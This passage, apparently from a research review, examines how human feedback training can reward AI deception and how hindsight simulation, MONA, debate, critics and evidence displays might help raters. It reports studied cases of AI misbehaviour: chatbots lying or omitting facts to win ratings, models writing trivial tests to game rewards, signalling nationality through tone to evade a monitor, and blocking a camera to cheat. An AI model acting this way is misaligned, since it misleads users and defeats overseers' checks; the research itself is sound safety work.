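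Suppose a customer needs a television with 8K resolution and the shop has none. A suitable purchase is worth 1, an unsuitable one −1, and no purchase 0. A chatbot falsely claims that one set has 8K, and the customer is 95% sure it does. The foresight value of buying the set is 0.95 × 1 − 0.05 × 1 = 0.9, but the hindsight value is −1. If the chatbot admits that no set qualifies, the customer buys nothing and both values are 0. The lie therefore gets a higher rating than the truth if raters judge before seeing the consequences, and a lower one if they judge after.

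An AI can get the same advantage without lying by emphasizing good points and leaving out bad ones. In Answer A, for example, the AI congratulates the person but doesn't mention withdrawal.

### Showing raters a simulated outcome

In reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, the method that Liang and colleagues propose, the rating comes later than usual:

1. A user talks to the AI. The user can be a real person or a language model playing one.
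2. The user decides what to do, such as which product to buy.
3. A *world model*, which can be another language model, simulates what happens next. Developers can leave the conversation out of its prompt, so that the AI's claims don't affect the simulation.
4. The rater sees the simulated outcome along with the conversation, and says which of two such interactions was better.
5. Developers train the AI on these comparisons with the usual methods.

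They first tested this without people. A language model with 70 billion parameters simulated the customers and raters and served as the world model, while the researchers trained models about a tenth of that size as shopping assistants. Each customer had three products to choose from, and only the assistant could see the full list of features. The researchers scored the true benefit as −1 for a product that failed the customer's requirement and 0 for buying nothing. A suitable product scored up to 1, depending on how close its price was to that of the cheapest suitable one.

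| How the assistant learned | Satisfaction (−1 to 1) | True benefit (−1 to 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings straight after the conversation | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| Ratings after a simulated outcome | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| The same, with the assistant's own small model as the world model | 0.49 | 0.12 |

Only an unsuitable purchase scores below zero, so an average of −0.71 means at least 71% of customers bought something that didn't meet their requirement. Yet they were almost as satisfied as the scale allowed. Immediate feedback also raised satisfaction and lowered true benefit when the assistants recommended restaurants or online courses.

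Liang and colleagues then recruited 200 people online and gave each a shopping task with a set requirement. Half used an assistant trained on immediate ratings and half used one trained on hindsight ratings. Participants asked about features and prices, decided whether to buy, and rated the service from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement. All participants rated the service again, and buyers chose whether to keep the product.

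| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction before the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True benefit | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

Before the outcome, people could hardly tell the two assistants apart. A developer who collected ratings only at that point would have had no reason to prefer the honest assistant.

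In this study, a language model gave all the feedback used in training, and people judged only the finished models, so the study doesn't show how well human raters would use simulated outcomes. The task also suits hindsight unusually well, because each customer had one clear requirement and a single fact settled whether the purchase met it.

### Luck, delay and faulty simulations

Most advice has less certain results, and people find it hard to separate a good decision from a lucky one. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, asked 20 students to rate medical decisions from −3 to 3. In one case, a man with a heart condition could have an operation that would relieve his pain and add five years to his life expectancy, but 8% of patients died from it. On average, the students rated his physician's decision to operate at 0.85 when they read that the operation succeeded,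 and at −0.05 when they read that the man died. They knew the odds in both versions, so they learned nothing more about the quality of the decision from the result.

*Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (Aiyer, Kam and colleagues, 2023) repeated the heart case with 692 people, each of whom read only one version. Ratings after success and after failure differed by 0.77 to 1.1 standard deviations, a large gap for a psychology experiment. Even among people who said that outcomes should not count, the gap was 0.64, so asking raters to ignore luck probably won't be enough to remove the effect.

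Knowing the outcome sometimes helps raters judge a decision. Baron and Hershey point out that outcomes are reasonable evidence when the judge doesn't know what the decision-maker knew, especially if the decision-maker has a motive to mislead. Raters judging an AI are often in that position.

Luck also matters less when developers average many numerical scores, because good and bad luck cancel out. It is more of a problem when raters compare answers. In the earlier antidepressant example, answer B is better on average, by 5.2 to 4.0, because withdrawal follows it only 5% of the time, compared with 30% for answer A. But suppose a rater sees one simulated outcome for each answer and picks the better one. A's outcome is a quick, painless stop 70% of the time, which is better than anything that can follow B. The rater therefore chooses A in 70% of comparisons, and training favours A.

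Showing the rater ten outcomes for each answer would help. B would then have the higher average about 59% of the time and A about 27%, and the rest would be ties. Detecting rare harms would take far more outcomes. If a side effect strikes one person in 1,000, there is a 90% chance that none of 100 simulated patients will have it.

Many consequences also arrive after any reasonable deadline for a rating. Liang and colleagues prove that the error from stopping early shrinks exponentially as the rater sees further ahead, but it can shrink slowly for someone who cares about next year almost as much as this week. If each week counts for 1% less than the one before, the first six weeks carry only about 6% of the total weight. A relapse a year later would hardly affect a rating given after six weeks, even though the relapse might matter most to the person.

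A simulation avoids the wait, but it can be wrong. Liang and colleagues argue that the AI has no incentive to distort a simulation that doesn't depend on what it tells the user. Such a simulation removes the reward for persuasion, but training will still favour any advice whose outcomes the simulator overrates. If the simulator put the risk of withdrawal after a sudden stop at 20% instead of 30%, A's average would rise to 6.0 and A would beat B.

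The simulator may also have to predict what people will do with the advice. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) reports a related test, in which a language model saw some of a buyer's choices between pairs of descriptions and predicted the rest. The model was right 61.6% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and the paper concludes that this is too low to replace human evaluation.

### Rewarding only what the overseer can foresee

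An AI that works over many steps can go further and change what its raters will see, as the agent that trimmed its own log did. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to remove the reward for this. In MONA, short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", the training is short-sighted, but the approval comes from an overseer who looks ahead.

Ordinary reinforcement learning credits each action with the rewards that come later. An agent can therefore learn to do something useless or harmful now because it makes a high reward easier to get afterwards. In MONA, the reward for a step has only two parts:

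$$r_{MONA}(s, a) = r^{I}(s, a) + r^{A}(s, a)$$

The first part is the immediate reward for taking action a in situation s. The second is the overseer's estimate of how much the action will help later, which must not depend on observing what the action led to. An agent can still learn a long plan, but only if the overseer can see why each step is worth taking.

Suppose an agent writes tests for a program and then writes the program. Thorough tests and trivial ones both earn 0.9 for being correct. The program later earns 0.5 if the tests are thorough and 1.0 if they are trivial. Ordinary training favours trivial tests because their total is 1.9, compared with 1.4 for thorough ones. Under MONA, the later score doesn't count towards the choice of tests, so both kinds earn 0.9. If an overseer adds even a little approval for thoroughness, thorough tests will score higher.

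Farquhar and colleagues ran an experiment much like this with a language model. The model trained in the ordinary way wrote trivial tests and got high scores, but its programs did badly on better tests it had not seen. The model trained with MONA scored lower in training but wrote better programs. To leave room for improvement, the researchers had told the model at the start that it was a bad programmer, which makes the setting somewhat artificial.

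In another experiment, a model rewrote loan applications without the applicant's nationality, then decided on each loan from the rewritten text. The researchers built the data so that nationality predicted the "correct" decision perfectly, while cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. With ordinary training, the model learned to signal nationality through the tone of the rewritten text, describing the same finances more favourably for some applicants than for others. The model trained with MONA did not learn to do this, and it scored about as well as possible without knowing nationality.

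The monitor itself seems to have mattered little, since in one run the researchers accidentally rewarded mentions of nationality and got broadly the same results. The loan experiment is therefore good evidence for short-sighted training, but it provides little evidence about the value of an overseer's foresight.

Farquhar and colleagues also tested a form of hindsight by letting a frozen copy of a model make the loan decision and using the result as approval for the summary. The model being trained soon learned to pass nationality to the frozen copy through the tone of its summaries. Making approval depend on outcomes brought the problem back, even though training was still short-sighted. But the outcome score counted only whether the decision was "correct". A rater who could also see that decisions varied with nationality might well have objected.

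Overseers can form their approval in many ways, which Farquhar and colleagues put in rough order from safest to least safe:

| What the approval depends on | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|
| Whether the step fits a plan the overseer could carry out | The AI can't use plans beyond the overseer's ability |
| The overseer's prediction of how useful the step will be | The AI may make the step look more useful than it is |
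| A prediction by a research team or a prediction market | The predictors may foresee a high score without mentioning that it comes from cheating |
| A simulation in which the overseer finishes the task | The AI may nudge the overseer into completing a cheat |
| A simulation in which the AI finishes the task | The AI can use any trick that works in the simulator |
| The real outcome | The same as in ordinary training |

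The Princeton method most resembles the simulation that the overseer finishes, with the user in the overseer's place. Farquhar and colleagues accept that this method addresses cheating within a single step, such as telling users what they want to hear, but warn that hindsight can encourage cheating over several steps. MONA gives an agent no reason to set up a future cheat, but the agent can still gain by making the current step look promising. A chatbot that exaggerates the features of a television, for example, would do as well under MONA as under ordinary RLHF. Farquhar and colleagues would rely on other methods, such as amplified oversight, to address that problem.

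MONA also prevents an AI from learning good strategies that its overseer can't recognise. In 2016, the Go program AlphaGo played a move against the champion Lee Sedol that experts took for a blunder and later called brilliant. An overseer who had to approve each move in advance would probably have discouraged it. Trusting the outcome was safe in that case because the rules of Go define winning exactly. Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025, which they considered too weak and too rarely used in high-stakes settings to justify its drawbacks.

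The loss in performance could be larger if the overseer's foresight is poor. In a third experiment, an agent had to push one box into a hole in view of a camera, but could cheat by blocking the camera and pushing in a second box. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports, from the original project's released data, that the agent cheated 91.5% of the time after ordinary training. After MONA with perfect approval, it never cheated and did the task as intended 99.9% of the time. Heath then replaced the perfect approval with predictions learned from examples. The best agent still never cheated, but it did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time. These runs lasted a few thousand training steps at most, compared with about a million originally, so the agent may not have had time to learn.

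### What will the AI do next?

When raters judge an unfinished course of action, they also have to guess how the AI will continue. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a car that can take a short road along the edge of a cliff or a longer road away from it. A rater who sees a clip of the car driving smoothly along the cliff may prefer it. But if the trained car is clumsier than the rater expects, that preference could send the car over the edge.

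Suppose the short road saves time worth 10 points and a fall loses 1,000. The short road is worth taking only if the chance of a fall is below 1%. A rater who puts the chance at 0.1% values the short road at 10 − 1 = 9 points more than the long one. If the trained car falls 5% of the time, the difference is 10 − 50 = −40, so the short road is worth 40 points less than the long one.

Dandekar and colleagues model this by scoring each action according to its *advantage*:

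$$A(s, a) = Q(s, a) - V(s)$$

Q(s, a) is the value of taking action a and then behaving as the rater expects the AI to. V(s) is the value of behaving as the rater expects from the start. The rater tends to prefer the clip with the higher total advantage, by the same formula as in other comparisons.

Ideally, raters would hold whatever beliefs lead to the best trained AI. This usually means judging a risky step by what the AI will be able to do after training, since its skill in the clip and the skill of a perfect driver may both be poor guides. Dandekar and colleagues prove a limit on the damage from wrong beliefs in a simplified setting, where raters compare single actions and make no random errors. If the rater misjudges the value of an action by δ, the trained AI loses at most δ/(1 − γ), where γ is how much each step counts relative to the one before. With γ = 0.9, an error of 1 point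 can lead to a loss of up to 10 points.

They also used a simulation to test the effect of accurate beliefs. An agent crossed a grid with a goal and a cliff, and made some of its moves at random no matter how well it had learned. The table compares raters who assumed the agent would make no random moves with raters who knew what share of its moves would be random.

| Share of random moves | Average return, rater assumes none | Average return, rater knows the true share |
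|---|---|---|
| 0% | 7.92 | 7.92 |
| 10% | 3.11 | 1.47 |
| 30% | −4.07 | −3.70 |
| 50% | −8.45 | −7.36 |

Knowing the agent's true skill helped raters train it when it was clumsy, but made their training worse when only 10% of its moves were random. Raters with accurate beliefs about an AI's skill therefore don't always train it best, although accurate beliefs are probably the safer choice when mistakes have serious consequences.

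To find out whether such beliefs affect real people, Dandekar and colleagues recruited 259 participants. One group watched a video of a self-driving car driving well, another watched the car drift across lanes and crash, and a third watched no video. Everyone then compared 15 pairs of clips, each with a faster, riskier drive and a slower, more careful one. After attention checks and balancing the groups, 138 people remained.

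Participants who had seen the crash preferred careful driving more strongly than those who had seen good driving did (p = 0.015). The effect was small, and neither group differed reliably from people who had seen no video. The analysis included only answers in which participants said they were extremely confident.

Dandekar and colleagues suggest telling raters about the AI's known limits, or showing them recent examples of its behaviour as training goes on. The second is easier to apply, since developers can't know in advance exactly how capable the trained AI will be. But a few well-chosen clips could mislead raters just as the videos in the experiment did.

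### How does the world work?

Raters can also be wrong about the environment. In *Empirical Evidence and Analysis of a Critical Pitfall in Reward Learning*, Shaheen, West and Zhang asked 211 people, mostly students, to help plan routes for an elf who wanted to reach a cookie without falling into holes. They told some participants that the ground was stable and others that it was slippery. The goal was the same for everyone, and nobody saw the elf move.

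Participants gave feedback by choosing between routes, dragging points on a route, and placing obstacles that made the elf plan a new route. With all three methods, people who believed the ground was slippery steered the elf further from the holes. Standard software would infer that they liked long routes, and an agent trained on that feedback would keep taking detours on solid ground.

The instructions moved people's feedback by about one standard deviation. Participants' stated beliefs about the risk of slipping accounted for roughly half of this shift when the map showed grass and a third when it showed ice. The rest may come partly from beliefs that the single question missed, or from participants doing what they thought the researchers wanted. So correcting raters' answers for their stated beliefs would have removed only part of the distortion.

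Watching the elf might have corrected some mistakes, but Shaheen and colleagues doubt that observation is enough. Someone who thinks an edge is dangerous may never let the agent near it, and so never learn that it is safe. Hindsight feedback has the same problem when raters see only the results of what people chose. In the Princeton study, participants who bought nothing got no further information, so a chatbot that scared them away from a good product would have kept its rating. A simulation can address this by also showing what would have happened after the rejected choice.

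### Which decisions suit each kind of feedback?

The choice depends mainly on how soon a result appears, how much chance affects it, and whether the AI can tamper with the evidence.

| Decision | When to judge | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a product to meet a clear need | After | The result comes soon, and one fact can expose a false claim |
| Stopping a drug, where the risks are known | Before, with the odds in front of the rater | One patient's luck says less than a good trial |
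| Moving records or money over many steps | Before each important step | The AI may be able to alter the evidence of success |
| An irreversible choice with effects decades later | Before | The result would come too late to prevent the harm |
| A move in Go | After | The rules define success, even when nobody understands the move |

Raters who judge an answer before seeing its consequences can still use evidence from other outcomes. A rater who reads a clinical trial learns what happened to thousands of other patients, and the AI that wrote the answer could not have influenced those results. MONA rules out approval that depends on the consequences of the agent's own action, so it allows this kind of evidence.

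Developers can also collect ratings both before and after people see the consequences, and train on only one set. In the Princeton study, satisfaction with the assistant trained on immediate ratings fell by 1.09 points once people learned the outcome, while satisfaction with the other assistant hardly changed. A developer who trained on immediate ratings could treat a similar drop as a warning that the AI was raising expectations it couldn't meet. This check would work best on conversations kept out of training. If developers kept adjusting the AI until the drop disappeared, they would be rewarding outcomes again, and the AI could learn to influence how those outcomes looked.

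## Which information makes raters more accurate, and when is it too much?

Raters who judge advice before seeing its results need to know what usually happens to people who follow it, and an AI can look this up for them. For the antidepressant question, a developer could have an AI search for prescribing guidance and show raters a few quotations beside answers A and B. The developer could also show the AI's reasoning, its verdict that B is better, and its confidence score. The raters would then have more information, but experiments suggest they might judge less accurately.

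Most of these experiments use questions with known answers, because researchers can't score the raters without them. The results are directly relevant to whether a rater will notice that answer A leaves out withdrawal, but less relevant to how far a chatbot should defer to an adult who wants to stop.

### Checking facts with an AI's help

The fullest comparison is Google DeepMind's *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025). Online workers judged the accuracy of 1,918 individual sentences from the Gemini chatbot's answers to real users in late 2023 and early 2024. Three specially trained raters had already checked each sentence, and their majority verdict counted as the right answer.

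The researchers also trained an AI to check facts. It splits a sentence into separate claims, searches the web, picks out quotations, explains what they imply for each claim, and gives a verdict. The researchers ran it 50 times on every sentence, took the most common verdict, and measured the AI's confidence as the share of usable runs that agreed with it. The AI was right 87.7% of the time, compared with 75.1% for individual raters working without it and 80.6% for a majority vote among them.

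The AI did much worse when its confidence was low. On the 280 sentences where its confidence was 62% or less, it was right 60.5% of the time, while the raters' majority vote was right 71.3%. Using the raters' verdicts for these sentences and the AI's for the rest gave 89.3% accuracy overall. Jain and colleagues then tested whether the AI could still help people judge these low-confidence sentences.

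They divided raters into ten groups of about 72. One group worked unaided, eight saw various parts of the AI's output, and one saw a "debate" made of two full outputs that argued for opposite verdicts. The table shows how accurately individual raters in five of these groups judged the 280 sentences.

| What raters saw | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong | All 280 sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
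| Nothing from the AI | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% |
| Search results | No clear change | No clear change | 68.7% |
| Search results and selected quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% | **73.3%** |
| The same, with reasoning and verdict | 86% | About 45% | 69.8% |
| Two full outputs with opposite verdicts | No clear change | No clear change | 64.9% |

The 45% is calculated from the other figures in its row and the AI's own accuracy. Only the selected quotations raised overall accuracy by more than chance could easily explain (p = 0.023). Raters who also saw the AI's reasoning and verdict did better still when the AI was right, but much worse than unaided raters when it was wrong. This is over-reliance, which means accepting an AI's answer or advice when it is wrong.

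Telling raters how confident the AI was did not prevent over-reliance. The confidence figures for these sentences were all 62% or lower, and the researchers had explained what the figures meant and warned all raters that the AI's output could be misleading. Yet when the AI was wrong, raters who saw the figures with the reasoning and verdict did significantly worse than unaided raters. Raters who saw only a verdict also did somewhat worse in those cases, but that difference could be chance.

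What to show raters depends on how often the AI is right. If raters kept the accuracies in the table, showing them the reasoning and verdict would make them more accurate than showing them quotations once the AI was right more than about 74% of the time. Above about 76%, the AI's own verdict would be more accurate than the rater's. These limits are rough, because raters would probably do better on easier sentences, but they leave only a narrow range in which showing raters everything is the best option.

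The benefit of quotations nearly disappeared as raters gained experience. In a follow-up, Jain and colleagues collected enough ratings with quotations to take majority votes, and overall accuracy was 91.3%, up from the earlier 89.3%. But some of these raters had practised since the earlier round. When the researchers repeated the comparison with a more experienced pool, accuracy was 90.5% with quotations and 90.3% without. Individual raters' unaided accuracy on the difficult sentences had risen from 67.3% to 74.1%, and showing them the full output with its confidence lowered it to 70.0%. The quotations may mostly have given novices the same improvement that they later gained through practice.

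### Evidence, conclusions and explanations

A rater who is shown only a quotation has to reach their own verdict. An AI can find the right page and still get the verdict wrong, for instance by overlooking a qualification. A rater who reads the quotation can correct that mistake, but may not look for it if the AI also gives its verdict and a plausible argument. Jain and colleagues suggest something similar, noting that the evidence may have been sound in some cases where the AI's verdict was wrong.

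Two features of their design probably mattered. A program checked that every quotation appeared word for word in the search results, so raters did not have to worry about invented sources. The AI also chose which passages to put first. Raters who had only the search results took the longest of any group and were no more accurate than unaided raters. Raters who had the quotations as well as the search results did better. They had more text available, but the AI had picked out the useful part.

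The AI in this experiment made mistakes but had no reason to mislead anyone. An AI trained to win approval might learn to choose true quotations that support a bad answer, and the experiment doesn't show how raters would cope with that.

Showing people an AI's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation, is a compromise between giving evidence and giving a conclusion. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*. On 122 questions where the AI was unsure, people's accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, just above the AI's own 37.7%. About two-thirds of the benefit came from questions the AI got right, where people improved by 17.4 percentage points. Where the AI was wrong, they improved by 5.3 points, which could be chance. People also tended to settle on the first suggestion, which was the AI's preferred answer, even when the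 second was correct.

An explanation can help protect raters from a bad conclusion only if they notice what is wrong with the argument. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) showed 800 people one moral situation each, in a picture and short text, along with an AI's reasoning and its verdict on whether the behaviour was acceptable. They had planted errors in most of the explanations and asked people whether they saw any.

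| Error in the explanation | Share of people who reported an error |
|---|---|
| None | 15.5% |
| A missing step or premise | 39.4% |
| An invented detail | 66.3% |
| A contradiction | 69.0% |

Since 15.5% of people reported an error where there was none, the true rate of noticing omissions may be lower than 39%. People who missed an error trusted the AI about as much as people who read a sound explanation. Park and colleagues acknowledge that some of them may have thought the missing step was too obvious to state.

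Omissions were also the most common fault in explanations that six AI models wrote without any planted errors, affecting roughly 56% to 68% of them. This is discouraging for the antidepressant case, where answer A's problem is an omission. AI checkers prompted to look for missing premises caught 90% of them but also wrongly objected to half of the sound explanations.

### AI critics

An AI critic points to a particular passage and describes what is wrong with it, so raters can check its conclusion on the spot. OpenAI built one for computer code, called CriticGPT. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) compared its reviews with those of people from the workforce that rated answers for ChatGPT. These reviewers had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each review.

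The researchers paid people to hide bugs in AI-written programs, and CriticGPT caught substantially more of them than human reviewers did. Other raters compared the reviews without knowing who wrote which, and preferred CriticGPT's to the humans' more than 80% of the time on planted bugs and 63% of the time on naturally occurring ones. CriticGPT also found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data that raters had marked as flawless.

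CriticGPT also reported bugs that did not exist. Longer reviews caught more real problems but contained more invented ones, so the developer had to choose a balance. People who edited CriticGPT's reviews produced more thorough reviews than people working alone, with fewer invented bugs than CriticGPT on its own. They caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT and usually missed the ones it had missed. They often deleted its comments and less often added their own, which suggests that they contributed mainly by filtering out false alarms.

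### When does debate help?

In a debate, two AIs defend opposite answers and a judge decides between them. Researchers usually compare debate with a single adviser, an AI that argues for one assigned answer, right or wrong, while the judge asks questions. Ordinary RLHF is closer to the single adviser, because the rater reads an AI's answer and nobody argues against it.

Early results on debate were mixed. Short debates did not improve judges' answers to reading-comprehension questions in 2022, according to *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026). *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) reported better results when the debaters had read a story that the judge could not see. Judges were right 84% of the time with human debaters and 74% with a single human adviser. With AIs, they were right 78% of the time with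 debaters and 80% with a single adviser, which is no real difference. The AIs of the time quoted the story less than half as densely as people did, and 35% of what they quoted in debates was repetition.

Stronger AIs did better in the same kind of test. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), human judges were more accurate with debate than with a single adviser, and their confidence was a better guide to whether they were right. But according to Carro and colleagues, other researchers found in the same year that debate did not consistently beat asking the judge directly when the debaters had no text hidden from the judge.

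Debate seems to help judges mainly by bringing out facts that one side would rather leave out. Suppose an article contains five facts that bear on a question, three favouring the right answer and two the wrong one. A judge who has not read the article and hears only an adviser for the wrong answer may learn just those two. In a debate, the opponent can quote the other three. A judge who has read the article already knows all five, so the debaters can only argue about how to weigh them, and the one defending the wrong answer may argue just as well as the other.

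This may partly explain why debate did not help in Jain and colleagues' experiment. Their raters could search the web, so the AI had no private source. Other weaknesses were that the researchers had not trained the AI to argue both sides and that raters had to read twice as much text as with the next longest form of help.

Recent experiments have moved from hidden stories to subjects that judges know little about or have wrong beliefs about. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people judged claims about COVID-19 before and after getting help from a debate or a single adviser. Debate raised their accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while accuracy with a single adviser fell slightly, from 61.4% to 60.0%.

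Carro and colleagues used little-known scientific and technical topics, such as "mirror life", hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image versions of life's molecules. Their experiments involved 507 people in total. The debaters were copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and each had three turns of up to 100 words. They had no private documents, but presumably still knew far more about these topics than the judges did. Debate raised the judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while a single adviser changed it from 51.3% to 48.8%.

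Debate improved accuracy by a statistically significant amount, but the evidence that it works better than the adviser is weaker than it looks. People who read debates started about ten points behind and finished about nine points ahead. With roughly 100 people in each condition, that final gap could be due to chance. The COVID-19 result is in the same direction, which makes a real advantage more likely.

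Debate was much less reliable when AIs were the judges. It raised the accuracy of GPT-5.2 from 84.9% to 90.4% but lowered that of Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, from 72.3% to 47.5%. A developer who replaces human raters with a cheaper AI can't assume that what helps people will also help the AI.

### Wording that changes the verdict

Some features of an answer affect raters' judgments but have no bearing on whether it is right. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, used hidden instructions to make language models answer the same requests in an authoritative or a cautious tone. Online raters marked the errors they saw, and the researchers carefully checked a sample themselves. Raters missed factual errors in general, and missed more in assertive answers.

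Raters made the opposite mistake with cautious answers. These had fewer factual errors than ordinary answers by the researchers' count, partly because they were shorter and made fewer claims, but raters reported more errors in them. Rewarding answers for seeming accurate would have trained a model to be less cautious.

Assertive answers also got higher scores for overall quality, with a correlation of 0.68. This alone doesn't show that tone raised the scores, since good answers may naturally sound more confident. The moral cases provide better evidence because Park and colleagues changed only a few words, such as "might" to "definitely", and kept the reasoning the same. People were less likely to notice errors when the wording was confident, reporting one in 40.5% of confident explanations and 50.4% of hedged ones. They agreed with the verdicts about equally in both cases.

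Developers could remove some of this effect by rewriting every answer in the same plain tone before raters check the facts. They also want raters to judge tone, so they would need a separate rating of the original answers. Much of the difference between answers A and B is in their warmth, and from the rewritten versions alone, developers wouldn't learn whether raters think B sounds patronising.

### When seeing more makes people worse

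Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, tested whether people correct a model's mistakes better when they can see how it works. In four experiments, 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a simple formula. Everyone saw the same predictions, but only some saw the formula, which used either two or eight facts about each apartment.

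The formula added $350,000 for each bathroom, whatever the number of bedrooms, so it greatly overpriced an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. Participants who could see the formula corrected this price less than those who could not, even though seeing the formula should have helped them spot the error. A second experiment with lower prices gave the same result.

The later experiments suggest that the cause was information overload, rather than people trusting the formula more once they understood it. Information overload is a fall in the quality of judgement caused by more information than a person can use. When a note pointed out that the apartment was unusual, the difference between the groups almost disappeared. People also corrected mistakes better when they had estimated every price themselves before seeing the formula. In the first two experiments, participants who saw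 the eight-part formula made the largest errors on ordinary apartments.

The simpler formula, which used only two facts, was easier to understand. People who saw it were best at predicting its output, but they were no better than others at deciding when to follow it. Asking raters whether they understand an AI's reasoning is therefore a poor test of whether they can catch its mistakes.

The written reasoning of current AI models is far longer than a price formula. Participants in *When the Chain Breaks* (2026) described such reasoning as too long, repetitive and badly organised. They struggled to follow it when the AI corrected itself or branched off, and different people focused on different parts. Some gave up on judging the reasoning itself and looked things up on the web. These self-reports of overload don't measure lost accuracy, but they fit the results with apartments.

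Raters also need more time to read more material. In Jain and colleagues' experiment, every form of AI help made raters slower. A developer with a fixed budget would get fewer ratings and lose some of the accuracy that comes from majority votes. If the developer kept the time per rating fixed, raters would have to skim. Wen and colleagues' raters worked under this kind of time pressure, but the researchers did not test how much extra time would have helped.

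### Tired and distressed raters

Raters' own state may also affect how much information they can use. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* proposes that long exposure to distressing material, high workloads and insecure work could change what raters prefer. It predicts that raters under strain will favour answers that offer immediate comfort and validation, which in the antidepressant case would be answer A.

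This is a hypothesis. Most of the evidence of strain comes from content moderators and safety labellers, and nobody has shown that strain changes preference ratings. But even a small change could matter. In the paper's illustrative example, strain affects a fifth of ratings and makes a comforting answer 15 percentage points more likely to win in those ratings. An even split between two answers then becomes 53 to 47, which is a score gap of 0.12 under the usual formula. With fully optimised training and the penalty weight of 0.1 used earlier for the antidepressant answers, strain would multiply the odds of the model giving the comforting answer rather than the other by about 3.3.

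Hiring more raters would not average out a pressure they all share, just as it would not make up for missing knowledge. Shared working conditions would also make their ratings less independent. By the paper's calculation, 1,000 raters in groups of 200, with a correlation of 0.1 within each group, provide only about as much information as 48 independent raters.

In the proposed audit, auditors would check whether raters' preferences drift during a session or change after a run of requests about subjects such as abuse or self-harm. If preferences stayed stable after controlling for topic, model version and rating instructions, the hypothesis would lose support. The auditors would need timestamps and preferably a code for each rater, which datasets don't always include. The same records could also reveal ordinary tiredness, which might make raters careless without pushing them towards comforting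 answers.

### What do the remedies cost?

Showing raters a short selection of evidence has the best direct support, at least for inexperienced raters. But whoever selects the evidence also decides what raters won't see, and the moral cases suggest that people are bad at noticing gaps. A summary in the AI's own words is riskier than a list of quotations because it brings back the AI's interpretation and tone.

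Developers can avoid overloading raters by letting them open the full record on request, but this depends on raters knowing when to ask. A rater who has never heard of antidepressant withdrawal has no reason to open a page about it. A short flag, like the note about the unusual apartment, can prompt them to look, but only if the developer or another AI already suspects that something is wrong.

The price experiments also suggest asking raters for their own judgement before showing them any help. This takes extra time on every case, and raters may then stick to their first answer despite good evidence. But it would also give the developer a record of how often the help changes raters' minds, and in which direction.

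Splitting a judgement into parts can reduce how much a rater has to consider at once. Xu and colleagues had an AI break each question into an average of about nine smaller ones and send people roughly the fifth it was least sure of. The AI then combined all the answers. Compared with people answering whole questions unaided, this method was 25 percentage points more accurate on questions about long passages and 10 points more accurate on questions that required web searches, but 41.7 points less accurate on graduate-level science questions. Each result rests on few questions, since the 122 questions came from eight sets.

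The method made no difference to accuracy in detecting deception because the system never had people judge whether the AI was behaving suspiciously. Given a conversation in which an AI might be hiding something, it had them judge only the contents, such as whether some gardening advice was correct. Similarly, raters could approve every sentence of answer A without anyone asking what it left out.

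When raters score accuracy, tone and relevance on separate scales, their general impression of an answer can still affect each score. Hosking and colleagues showed raters some answers that belonged to a different request. Raters rightly called them irrelevant, but also reported more factual errors in them, although the mismatch didn't affect whether the statements were true. Giving each scale to a different rater would reduce this problem but cost more.

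Paying raters to try harder helps only a little. Jain and colleagues offered some raters double pay if at least 80% of their ratings were correct, and these raters seemed to take longer. Without AI help, they were more accurate on sentences the AI had got wrong (67.1%, compared with 61.4% for raters not offered the bonus), but their overall accuracy hardly changed. When shown the AI's reasoning and verdict, they still relied on the AI too much. Extra time is probably more useful when raters have something specific to check.

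Asking several people to judge separately is often more effective than asking one person to try harder, though voting can't make up for a fact that most of the voters don't know. Carro and colleagues found that the accuracy of majority votes rose from 43.1% before people read a debate to 62.5% afterward. When people discussed the question after reading a debate, their accuracy stayed at about 62%.

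Developers can send difficult cases to experts, but they first have to know which cases are difficult, and the AI's confidence is an imperfect guide. In Xu and colleagues' deception tests, it was no better than chance at separating the AI's right answers from its wrong ones. It worked much better in Jain and colleagues' fact-checking, but still missed about half of the AI's mistakes. The AI's accuracy figures imply that it made about 236 mistakes, of which about 111 were among the 280 sentences that went to people. The other 125 were among sentences on which the AI was confident, so no rater would have seen them. Developers could also send experts a random sample of the confident verdicts, but only about one in 13 would be wrong, so the experts would spend most of their time confirming correct answers.

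## When is it better for raters not to know something?

Raters who could ignore whatever they can't use would never suffer from information overload. In 1951, the statistician David Blackwell proved a theorem which implies that someone who decides alone and reasons perfectly never does worse, on average, with more information.

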